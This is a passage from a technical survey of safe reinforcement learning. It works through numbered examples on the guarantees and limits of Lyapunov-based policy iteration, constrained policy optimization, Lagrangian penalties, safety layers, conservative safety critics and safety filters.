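Their own analysis lets the features change. For a suitable class of value functions, a two-layer network with width of order $\sqrt T$ is enough for the average regret to tend to zero, or about 1,000 units for $T$ = one million episodes, ignoring constants. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* that analyses of this type require sparse networks and assume that training finds the best possible weights, which gradient descent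 cannot guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues instead analysed gradient descent and proved that a deep Q-network's weights approach the correct ones at a steady rate, to within an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where *N* is the number of samples in the replay memory. In an experiment on the Atari game *Pong*, the error in the test score shrank at roughly this rate as *N* grew from 400 to 2,500.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal values exactly, that samples from the replay memory are independent, and that the initial weights are already close to the correct ones. Nobody can check the last assumption in advance, because the correct weights are unknown. Zhang and colleagues defend it as the best available assumption because a deep network's training objective has so many local optima.

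Neither analysis includes a safety constraint. In both, the agent explores with *ε-greedy* actions, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it estimates to be best. The robot on the cliff grid keeps falling because it explores in the same way.

### When the assumptions are only nearly true

Real problems are rarely exactly linear. Jin and colleagues also studied problems in which the transition probabilities and rewards differ from a linear model by at most ε. Their algorithm still works with a larger exploration bonus, but its return in each episode may fall short of the optimum by up to about $\varepsilon DH^2$, and more data cannot remove this loss. With ten features, 20 steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is 4 out of a maximum return of 20. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 40, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

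This result concerns reward only. The safety proofs of Amani and colleagues and Kitamura and colleagues assume exact linearity, and a small deviation can invalidate them. Suppose the cost of driving at speed *v* is *v*², the cost limit is 0.5, and the agent models the cost as a straight line. If its data are spread evenly over speeds between 0 and 0.5, the best line is about 0.5*v* − 0.04. At *v* = 1, the line predicts a cost of 0.46, but the true cost is 1. With enough data, the confidence margin becomes very small, because it measures only uncertainty about the best line, not the line's error, so the agent would consider a speed of 1 safe.

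An agent that knew ε could add a permanent safety margin. But if errors in expected cost accumulate as reward errors do in Jin and colleagues' analysis, the margin of $\varepsilon DH^2$ must be smaller than ξ, the gap between the safe policy's cost and the budget. With ten features, 20 steps and ξ = 0.1, ε must be below 0.000025. With a larger ε, even the safe policy would fail the check, and the agent might never try another policy.

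The assumption of a known safe policy is just as important. Kitamura and colleagues' agent runs this policy in the first episodes and again whenever it is uncertain. If the policy's true cost is above the budget, the agent violates the constraint each time it runs the policy.

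## Can each policy update be kept within the safety budget?

Researchers can prove that every update to a safe policy produces another safe policy when they use exact tables. If they use neural networks instead, the update relies on estimated costs, and errors in those estimates can make the new policy exceed the safety budget.

### Turning one budget into a limit at every state

A CMDP's budget covers a whole episode, but a learner usually improves its policy one state at a time. Slightly riskier choices in 100 states may each look harmless but together exceed the budget.

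Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for tables with a *Lyapunov function*, a tool that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Here it is a number *L(s)* for each state, which limits the expected cost from that state until the end of the episode. It is at most *d* in the starting state $s_0$ and zero once the episode has ended. The agent may use a policy π only if, in every state,

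$$c(s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\le L(s)$$

where *c(s)* is the safety cost of the state.

*L* works like a spending allowance. If a state has an allowance of 3 and a cost of 1, the next state's allowance must average at most 2. The policy can move to a state with an allowance of 3 half the time if it moves to a state with an allowance of 1 the other half.

The condition keeps the expected cost of an episode within the budget. The cost of the first step plus the average allowance left afterwards is at most $L(s_0)$. The same bound holds for the expected cost of the first two steps plus the average allowance left after them, and so on until the episode ends and the allowance is zero. The expected total cost is therefore at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most *d*.

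An older method divides the budget evenly over the longest possible episode. With a budget of 5 and up to 200 steps, each step may have an expected cost of at most 0.025. This is also safe, but an agent that crosses 100 harmless states cannot save the unused budget for a risky state later. A Lyapunov function can allow a higher cost in the states where the agent needs it.

### Safe policy iteration

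To build *L*, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that meets the budget. The baseline's own expected future cost satisfies all the conditions, but it leaves no room for riskier choices. They therefore add an extra allowance Δ to every step. The simplest version spreads the unused part of the budget evenly:

$$\Delta=\frac{d-J_C(\pi_B)}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here $J_C(\pi_B)$ is the baseline's expected cost per episode and $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is its expected number of steps. With a budget of 5, an expected baseline cost of 2 and an average episode length of 30 steps, the extra allowance is (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1 per step, so the starting state has an allowance of 2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5.

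Safe policy iteration needs a safe starting policy and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected cost and episode length, and from these Δ and *L*.
2. Compute the current policy's expected return from every state.
3. In each state, find the action probabilities with the highest expected return that satisfy the condition on *L*. This is a small linear program for each state.
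4. Use the result as the new baseline.

Chow and colleagues proved three properties of the algorithm. If the current policy meets the budget, so does the next one, by the argument above. The return never decreases in any state, because the current policy satisfies its own condition and step 3 can always keep that policy. The policies also converge if the algorithm adds small *regularisers*, terms that break ties between equally good solutions.

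The proof does not guarantee that the final policy is the best safe one. Suppose a robot passes two shortcuts, each with an expected cost of 0.1, and the budget is 0.1. One shortcut saves one step and the other saves five. If the starting policy takes the worse shortcut, it has no budget left, so Δ is zero and the robot may not add the better one. Step 3 never gives up the worse shortcut, because doing so would lower the return, even though it would free the budget for the better one.

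To guarantee that the permitted policies include an optimal one, Chow and colleagues assume that the baseline is already close to optimal. Their assumption implies that the two policies' action probabilities differ in every state by at most

$$\frac{d-J_C(\pi_B)}{2\,T_{\max}^2\,c_{\max}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the longest possible episode and $c_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step. With 200 steps, a highest cost of 1 and the numbers above, the difference can be no more than 0.0000375. Checking the assumption also requires a good estimate of the distance to the optimal policy, which the agent does not know.

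The algorithm did better in experiments than this suggests. Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a 25 by 25 grid. It could drive through obstacles, but each one used 1 unit of the safety budget, and 5% of its moves took it to a random neighbouring cell. With a known model, safe policy iteration found policies that stayed within the budget and earned good returns whether obstacles covered none of the grid or half of it. The older methods that impose stricter limits were safe but hardly improved on the baseline.

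The calculation is also faster than solving the whole CMDP exactly. On a 60-by-60 grid, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each, or 25 minutes in total, compared with more than two and a half hours for a linear program over all states and actions.

### Replacing the tables with networks

For larger problems with unknown dynamics, Chow and colleagues developed two deep versions, *safe DQN* and *safe DPI*. Both train separate networks to predict the return, the safety cost and the number of steps left in the episode. They estimate *L* from the cost and step predictions.

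 Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the current policy and store the transitions in a replay memory.
2. Train the three networks on random samples from the memory.
3. Estimate Δ from the predicted cost and length of an episode.
4. For a batch of stored states, compute the best action probabilities that satisfy the estimated condition on *L*.
5. Train a policy network to reproduce these probabilities, a step called *policy distillation*.

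Safe DQN predicts the return of the best permitted actions, as Q-learning does, whereas safe DPI predicts the return of the current policy.

The safety proof no longer covers these algorithms, because each of its main steps is now approximate. The expected costs are estimated by networks that bootstrap on off-policy data. The algorithm imposes the condition only on the states in a batch and relies on the policy network to generalise to the rest. The policy network may also fail to reproduce the computed probabilities. If, at every step, these errors raise the expected cost by 0.05 more than the condition allows, a 30-step episode can exceed the budget by 1.5.

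An error in the baseline's predicted cost changes the true cost the algorithm permits by the same amount. In the earlier example, the baseline costs 2 and the budget is 5. If the network predicts a cost of 1, the extra allowance becomes 4/30 ≈ 0.133 per step. Even if everything else is exact, the algorithm permits a true cost of 2 + 30 × (4/30) = 6.

The excess can grow over later rounds. Suppose the network always predicts half the true cost, episodes still last 30 steps, and each new policy uses its whole allowance. A policy that costs 6 then appears to cost 3, which is 2 below the budget of 5, so the next policy may cost 8. That policy appears to cost 4, so the one after it may cost 9. The true cost approaches 10, twice the budget, because the network predicts a cost of 10 as 5. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found underestimates of this kind in several deep methods, so they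 are a realistic concern.

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms for about 20,000 episodes on the 25 by 25 grid, with obstacles in 30% of the cells. The agent received either its position or an image of the whole map, and the budget was 1 or 5 obstacles per episode. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal with good returns, and once they had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. A Lagrangian method violated the constraint more often and usually earned less.

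These results do not test safety from the first episode. The proof requires a safe starting policy, but Chow and colleagues started from a randomised one to make the task harder. They also reported costs as curves averaged over 20 trials, which can hide violations in individual trials.

### Continuous actions

A robot that sets its speed or steering angle has infinitely many actions, so the small linear programs no longer work. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) proposes two replacements, both using a linear approximation of the cost.

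One version corrects the action itself. If the baseline's speed is 1, each extra unit of speed raises the expected future cost by 0.5, and Δ is 0.1, the robot may go at most 0.2 faster than the baseline. If the policy network proposes a speed of 1.5, a final layer reduces it to 1.2. The correction is only as accurate as the network's estimate of how cost changes with speed.

The other version corrects the policy's weights. In principle, the new weights have to satisfy the condition in every state, but a continuous problem has infinitely many states, so Chow and colleagues average the condition over sampled states. This makes the update practical, but cautious choices in some states can offset a risky choice in another, so the average can satisfy the condition even when that state violates it.

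Chow and colleagues describe their algorithms as safe throughout training if one ignores errors from function approximation. In a simulated navigation task, a robot had to keep the total energy of its collisions below a limit. All the methods they tested, including their own, ended above the limit. They attribute this to approximation errors and randomness, and also suggest that the limit was too strict.

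In most of the locomotion experiments, versions that used off-policy data learned faster than on-policy versions but controlled the cost less closely.

### What constrained policy optimization guarantees

The averaged condition is the same constraint that CPO uses. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) estimates the cost of an updated neural network policy from data the current policy has already collected, so the new policy doesn't have to be run before the update to measure its cost.

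The estimate uses the *cost advantage* $A_C(s,a)$, which is how much the expected future cost changes if the agent takes action *a* once and then returns to its current policy. CPO looks for the policy π with the highest estimated return that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and costs are discounted. The average uses states that $\pi_k$ visits and actions that π would choose there. This would give the exact cost if the average used the states that π visits, but nobody knows those before running it.

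Suppose a robot on the cliff grid usually walks two rows above the cliff. One step down is safe if the robot then returns to its old policy. A new policy that takes two steps down sends the robot over the cliff, but the data contain few visits to the lower row, so the danger adds little to the estimate.

CPO therefore keeps the new policy close to the current one. The estimates have the correct value and slope at the current policy, so they are most reliable for small changes. CPO limits the average *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, to a small number δ, and the policies within this limit form a *trust region*. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a variant of CPO, uses the same kind of estimate and trust region.

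Achiam and colleagues proved that if an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Under the theorem, the new policy can therefore exceed the budget, but only by a limited amount. The excess does not add up from one update to the next, because every update is computed with the same budget *d*.

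The limit is very loose at the experimental settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. Even if $A_{\max}$ is only 0.01, it allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by up to 56, though the experiments used budgets between 0.1 and 10. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 200, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee when $A_{\max}$ = 0.04.

A stricter version of the update has no violations in theory, because it adds a penalty for the worst-case error to the estimated cost. But the penalty is so steep that the policy can hardly change. With $A_{\max}$ = 0.01 and a policy that is 3 below its budget, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.000028 if the estimated cost stays the same. Achiam and colleagues chose the trust region to permit larger steps, and allowed a KL divergence of 0.01, about 350 times as much.

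### From the theorem to the code

Achiam and colleagues' program approximates the update in the theorem. It replaces the return and the cost with linear functions of the network's weights, and the KL divergence with a quadratic function. This makes the problem easy to solve but adds an error that grows with the size of the step. The simplified problem still involves a matrix too large to invert, so the program approximates the solution using conjugate gradients.

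A *line search* then checks the proposed step and shortens it until the estimated cost is within the budget. This catches some of the errors from the simplified functions, but the check uses the same sampled data and cost predictions as the update, so it cannot detect a danger that is missing from those data.

The measured cost of the current policy is also uncertain. In the simulated humanoid task, each update used 50,000 steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or about 50 full episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, the average over 50 episodes would have a standard error of about 2.8, which is large compared with the budget of 10.

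Sometimes the current policy is so far over the budget that no policy in the trust region meets it. The theorem then does not apply, and the program takes a step that only reduces the cost. It may need several such steps to get back within the budget.

Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to allow for all these errors. In most tasks, they trained another network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added it to the cost. In their experiments, the margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors, but it depends on a network that has no guarantee.

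In the simpler tasks, CPO kept the measured cost almost exactly at the limit, which suggests that it can control average cost in practice. But the theorem would have allowed far larger violations, so the result comes from the approximations and their tuning.

### Why a Lagrangian penalty arrives late

Lagrangian methods are simpler than CPO because they leave the learning algorithm almost unchanged. After measuring the current policy's cost, they adjust the penalty's multiplier λ:

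$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,[J_C(\pi_k)-d]\big)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The multiplier falls again while the cost is below the budget. Methods that adjust the policy and the multiplier together are called *primal-dual* methods.

The learned multiplier, which sets how heavily safety violations are penalized, can take a long time to reach a useful value. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot (an "ant") to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. Fixing the multiplier at 1 led to massive safety violations, while fixing it at 5 stopped the ant from learning to earn any reward. A learned multiplier therefore has to reach a value between the two.

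With their step size of α = 0.01 and a policy that exceeds the budget by 10, the multiplier λ rises by 0.1 per update, so it takes ten updates to get from 0 to 1. Each update used about 200 episodes, so the ant would be over budget for about 2,000 episodes before λ reached 1, which was still too low. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes λ overshoot, so that the policy becomes too cautious.

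Starting with a high penalty weight does not solve the problem either. In two tasks with a simpler robot, Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000, which kept the policy within the budget but could greatly reduce its return. λ also falls while the policy is cautious, so it may be too low when the agent discovers a new risky behaviour. The ant roughly met its constraint until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

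CPO avoids this particular delay because it computes a new multiplier from scratch for every update.

### Convergence on average and convergence of the last policy

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. The risky route has a cost of 1 and earns 1 more unit of reward than the safe route, which has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy takes the risky route 10% of the time.

A Lagrangian learner that always switches to the best policy for the current multiplier λ never finds this mixture. It always takes the risky route when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. With α = 0.1, each risky policy raises λ by 0.09 and each safe policy lowers it by 0.01. The learner starts with 12 risky policies in a row, then repeats a cycle of nine safe policies and one risky one.

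The average cost over one cycle is exactly 0.1, so the method converges on average. But every tenth policy has an expected cost of 1, ten times the budget. A network usually changes more gradually, so its cost swings more smoothly around the budget.

Many convergence proofs for primal-dual methods cover only this kind of average. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reviews these proofs. One well-known method, NPG-PD, converges on average for a single constraint if the learner has exact gradients and some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. Its bound on the number of updates also grows with the size of the problem.

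*Last-iterate convergence* is a stronger result, in which the latest policy itself approaches the best safe one. The review lists two methods that achieve this for a single constraint, RPG-PD and OPG-PD. According to the review, researchers are now seeking guarantees that cover several constraints and do not depend on the number of states. Work on the subject continues, for example in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (October 2026).

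Regularisation is one way to stop the cycling. In the two-route example, a small bonus for random choices makes the agent change its behaviour gradually as the price changes. With a bonus of 0.1 times the *entropy*, a standard measure of randomness, the probability of taking the risky route is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/0.1}}$$

Starting from λ = 0 with the same step size, the multiplier now rises steadily towards 1.22, where *p* is exactly 0.1. The policies no longer cycle, and the last iterate converges to the best safe policy. But *p* approaches 0.1 from above, so every policy during learning exceeds the budget.

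### Faster multipliers

Recent deep methods are designed to make the multiplier respond sooner. An *augmented Lagrangian* adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost. If the penalty is 0.1 times half the square, an excess of 10 immediately raises the effective multiplier by 1, whereas the ordinary update in the ant example took ten rounds to do so.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to safety limits that must hold in every state. A network supplies a separate multiplier for each state, which makes the oscillation worse. Because the network generalises, it can also assign large multipliers to safe states near a hazard. The quadratic penalty is meant to reduce the oscillation by compensating for the multiplier's delay.

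The textbook also describes *PID Lagrangian* methods, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adapted from control engineering in 2020. These methods add two terms to the ordinary multiplier, one that depends on the current excess and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. If the budget is 10 and the cost rises from 6 to 9, the ordinary multiplier still falls because both values are below the budget. A term equal to 0.1 times the increase would add 0.3 to the multiplier before any violation occurs.

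*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and compensating for it. The ordinary and PID Lagrangian updates are special cases of this method. The paper reports less oscillation in simulation, but the method has not yet been tried on real robots. Controllers of this kind still depend on costs measured from policies that the agent has already run, so if a single update takes the cost from well below the budget to well above it, they can respond only after the violation.

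## Can a separate check on each action protect a deep learner?

A separate check examines each action just before the agent takes it and replaces the action if it seems unsafe. If the check is reliable, it can keep a deep learner safe even if the learner's own estimates never converge. However, many checks are themselves neural networks and have the same problems.

### Correcting an action one step ahead

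Many machines have measurements that must stay within fixed limits, such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a *safety layer* to the end of the policy network to enforce such limits. The layer uses a simple model of how an action changes a measurement over one step:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

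Here $c(s)$ is the current measurement, $c(s')$ is the next one, and *a* is the action, written as a list of numbers. A small network supplies $g(s)$, which gives the effect of each part of the action in the current state. If the predicted measurement is above its limit *C*, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction down to the limit:

$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big)$$

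Suppose a robot is 0.8 m along a track, must not pass the 0.9 m mark, and moves 0.1 m per step for each unit of speed. If the policy proposes a speed of 2, the model predicts a position of 1.0 m. The formula gives λ = 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the layer reduces the speed to 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.

With the linear model, this calculation takes almost no computing time. Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that predicts the measurement from the state and action together. That network also corrected unsafe actions, but it needed a numerical search for every action, and the search was unstable and could end at a poor solution.

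The formula assumes that only one limit restricts the action at a time. If an action would break several limits, the layer makes only the correction with the largest λ. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tests, but in a narrow gap, a correction away from one wall could push a robot into the other.

Looking only one step ahead is a more serious restriction, because a vehicle may need several steps to stop. A vehicle that moves at 0.1 units per second and can slow down by 0.1 units per second every second needs 0.05 units to stop. At twice the speed, it needs 0.2. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the layer's limits slightly inside the true ones. In their simulated spaceship tasks, the layer began to correct actions 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. A margin like this works only if the vehicle approaches slowly enough.

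They tested the layer with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The agent set the speed of a ball in two tasks and controlled a spaceship's engines in the other two. With the safety layer, none of the ten training runs on each task had a violation in the test episodes that followed each training episode. Plain DDPG had many violations, and so did a version that lost reward near the walls, at all six penalty distances they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

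No theorem guarantees this result, and the count leaves out the data collection before learning began, when the agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task. An episode ended early if the agent broke a limit. On a real machine, a cautious backup controller would have to take over at that point.

A more accurate model did not always make the safety layer more effective. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode of data collection, the model's predictions were more accurate than when the agent chose a new random action at every step, but the safety layer worked less well. Dalal and colleagues concluded that the variety of the data matters more than the average error.

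### Predicting the probability of failure

Some dangers take many steps to develop. A *safety critic* is a network that predicts the future safety penalties from an action or its probability of leading to failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure, which counteracts the underestimates common in deep methods. The agent's only safety information is a signal when it fails, and failure ends the episode.

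The critic's training objective is

$$\min_{Q_C}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where *y* is the usual bootstrapped target and α is a weight. The last term fits the predictions to their targets. The first part raises the predictions for actions that the current policy would choose, and lowers them for actions in the data.

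The objective makes the critic cautious on average, but not for every action. With a table, if the policy takes an action with probability *p*, and that action makes up a share *q* of the data for the state, the critic's prediction for that action settles at $y+\alpha(p-q)/q$. Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. If the first action makes up 5% of the data, the prediction for it rises by 0.09. The second makes up the other 95%, and the prediction for it falls by about 0.005. The average over the policy's choices is then about 0.04 too high, as intended, but the prediction for the second action is slightly too low.

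The agent uses the critic in two ways. When it updates its policy, it solves a problem like CPO's, with the critic's overestimates in place of the true cost advantages. When it acts, it draws an action from the policy and accepts it only if the predicted probability of failure is at most

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(d-\hat J_C)$$

where *d* is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat J_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of episodes. With γ = 0.99, *d* = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If an action doesn't pass, the agent draws another, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted probability of failure.

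Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

$$d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The last term is the same as in CPO's bound. The sampling error ζ shrinks as the agent collects more episodes, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. If Δ is large enough, it cancels the other errors, and every policy stays within *d*.

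With γ = 0.99, a trust region of δ = 0.01 and $A_{\max}$ = 0.01, the last term is 14, although a probability can't exceed 1. Cancelling it requires an average overestimate of 0.14, nearly five times a budget of 0.03. But a critic this pessimistic would probably reject almost every action at a threshold of 0.0002.

The agent then has to take a rejected action, which the proof does not allow. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, but report that it held for most of training. They also prove that the total number of failures grows more slowly than the amount of data if the limit *d* shrinks on a suitable schedule. That proof relies on visit counts for every state and action, which a network does not have.

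Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with four training runs per task. The tasks included driving around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. Compared with earlier safe methods, it reduced the failure rate by up to 50%, with similar or better reward. But they still saw quite a few failures when they set *d* to zero, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limit. An agent that starts without data has to fail to learn what a failure is, so some failures are unavoidable in this setting.

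*Recovery RL*, introduced by Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues in 2020, adds a second policy. The method first trains a safety critic on recorded data that include violations. If the critic predicts that a proposed action's risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce that risk chooses the action instead. This can help when every action the main policy is likely to propose is dangerous, since sampling from that policy again would not help. But the critic both triggers the recovery policy and helps train it, so if it underestimates the risk, the agent can be left without protection. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, instead switches to a prior policy that is already safe.

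### Learning which states leave a way out

A safety critic for the current policy has to change as the policy changes. A critic can instead learn whether some sequence of actions can still avoid failure. By that standard, a car heading for a wall is safe if it has enough room to brake, even if its current policy would not brake.

Let ℓ(*s*) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a failure state. The quantity of interest is the lowest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the next state *s′* depends only on the current state and action, this value satisfies

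$$V(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V(s')\big\}$$

The agent can stay safe if and only if *V* is zero or more in its current state. The equation uses a minimum instead of a sum because a good margin later cannot make up for a crash.

This equation can have many solutions, so it does not identify the right one. If a parked robot has a margin of 2 and can only stay where it is, the equation becomes *V* = min{2, *V*}. Every number up to 2 satisfies it, including −5. A learner that starts at −5 would classify the robot as doomed and never correct the mistake.

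Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V(s')\big\}$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now *V* = 2. With γ = 0.9, an initial estimate of −5 has an error of 7, which falls to 6.3 after one update and 5.67 after two. In general, taking a minimum or a maximum cannot increase the largest error in a table, and the factor γ shrinks it. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, so a tabular version of Q-learning converges to the solution under the usual conditions.

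The discount also makes distant dangers look less serious. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 now but will inevitably enter a permanent failure state, with a margin of −1, in *k* steps. Its discounted value is $1-2\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.9, this is −0.8 one step before the failure but positive seven or more steps before it, so the robot appears safe when it can no longer avoid failing. With γ = 0.995, the value is positive only 139 or more steps before the failure. Raising γ towards 1 reduces the error further but slows convergence.

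As with ordinary values, the convergence proof no longer applies if a network replaces the table. The alternative is to solve the equation numerically on a grid, but Oh and colleagues note that this doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions.

Even with a table, the agent usually has to cross from safe to unsafe states many times before it learns where the boundary is. Researchers therefore tend to train such a check in a simulator before the main task begins.

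### What a perfect filter guarantees

Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect safety checks avoids these problems by assuming that the check already exists. They call the check a *safety filter* and treat it as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the learner observes only the resulting reward and next state.

Let Ω be the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever with probability 1. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. It is *least restrictive*, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary.

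On the slippery cliff grid, Ω contains all 37 states in which the robot can act. Only "up" is safe in the ten cells above the cliff, and only "left" is safe in the starting cell, so the filter replaces any other action in those cells with the safe one. It never intervenes in the other 26 cells.

If such a filter exists and every episode starts in Ω, the theorem guarantees three things:

- *Safety during learning.* Every trajectory stays in Ω, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces.
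- *Convergence.* If an algorithm has a convergence guarantee for ordinary problems with discounting and bounded rewards, the guarantee also applies to the filtered problem.
- *An optimal safe policy.* A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered problem, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The first claim holds because each action leads to a state in Ω, where the filter can again supply a safe action. The second holds because the filter does not change over time. With the filter in place, the learner faces an ordinary decision problem with its own transition probabilities and rewards.

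For the third claim, Oh and colleagues compare two Bellman operators. One takes the maximum over safe actions in the original problem, and the other takes it over all proposed actions in the filtered problem. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both maxima range over the same choices. The operators are therefore identical, and because they are contractions, they have the same single solution.

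The filter also removes the conflict between Q-learning's convergence guarantee and safety. The robot can keep proposing "down" above the cliff, as the convergence proof requires, and each time it moves up or slips sideways instead. It can update all 148 entries in the table without falling.

But the theorem does not give a convergence guarantee to an algorithm that lacked one. Oh and colleagues state that the step sizes and the coverage of states and actions must still meet the conditions of the original proof. Their examples include tabular Q-learning and soft policy iteration, the exact procedure that SAC approximates. The second claim does not help a deep network. In the two-state example from the section on convergence, no state is unsafe, so a perfect filter would never intervene and the weight would diverge as before.

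The first claim does apply to deep networks. A perfect filter can guarantee safety during learning even if the network doesn't converge. A network whose estimates diverge may choose useless actions, but the filter still blocks unsafe ones.

The guarantee holds only if the system starts inside Ω, because no policy that depends only on the current state can guarantee safety from outside it. Ω may be empty if the disturbances have no upper limit. For example, if wind gusts follow a normal distribution, a drone near a building always has a tiny chance of meeting one strong enough to crash it. An engineer would have to assume a maximum gust, and the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

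### A learned filter and a simulated stop

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the *Goal* task, a small car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the *Circle* task, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing a wall. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps per run on *Goal* and 150,000 on *Circle*.

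Both filters used the same networks. Before the main task, Oh and colleagues trained a fallback policy and a safety value for 2 million steps, using the reachability approach that Fisac and colleagues introduced. The filters used these networks differently:

- The *value-based filter* looked up the learned safety value. If the value indicated that the proposed action was safe, the car took it. Otherwise, the fallback policy chose the action.
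- The *rollout-based filter* simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepted the action only if the simulated car reached a safe stop.

The value-based filter allowed some violations on both tasks, though fewer than either CPO or plain SAC. The rollout-based filter allowed none in any of the ten runs. SAC with either filter earned at least as high a return as CPO and plain SAC. On *Circle*, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a higher return than the other methods, possibly because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

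The rollout-based filter is reliable even though its fallback policy is a network. Suppose a simulation has shown that the fallback policy will bring the car to a safe stop from its current state. If the next proposed action also passes the simulation, the car takes it and again has a safe way to stop. If the action fails, the car follows the fallback policy, which the earlier simulation already tested. As long as the simulations are accurate, a poor fallback policy can make the filter reject more actions but not accept a dangerous one.

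The value-based filter has no such protection. If the network gives a doomed state a high safety value, the car may enter it. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the filter and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations. On a real robot, that tuning could cause violations.

The rollout-based filter needs an accurate simulator and a known safe state in which to stop. It also runs up to 100 simulated steps for every real one, or up to 15 million in a single run on *Circle*. A stationary car is safe in both tasks because nothing else moves towards it. In traffic, the simulation would also have to predict what other drivers will do.

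This filter also isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it rejects a safe action if its fallback policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better driver could avoid the obstacles. The safety argument still holds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an optimal policy here, so the high returns on the two tasks are an experimental result.

The zero-violation count covers only the main task. It excludes any crashes during the 2 million steps of preparation, which were 20 times as long as a training run on *Goal*. Crashes in a simulator cause no damage, but a team without a simulator would have to obtain the fallback policy some other way.

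### Shields and barrier functions

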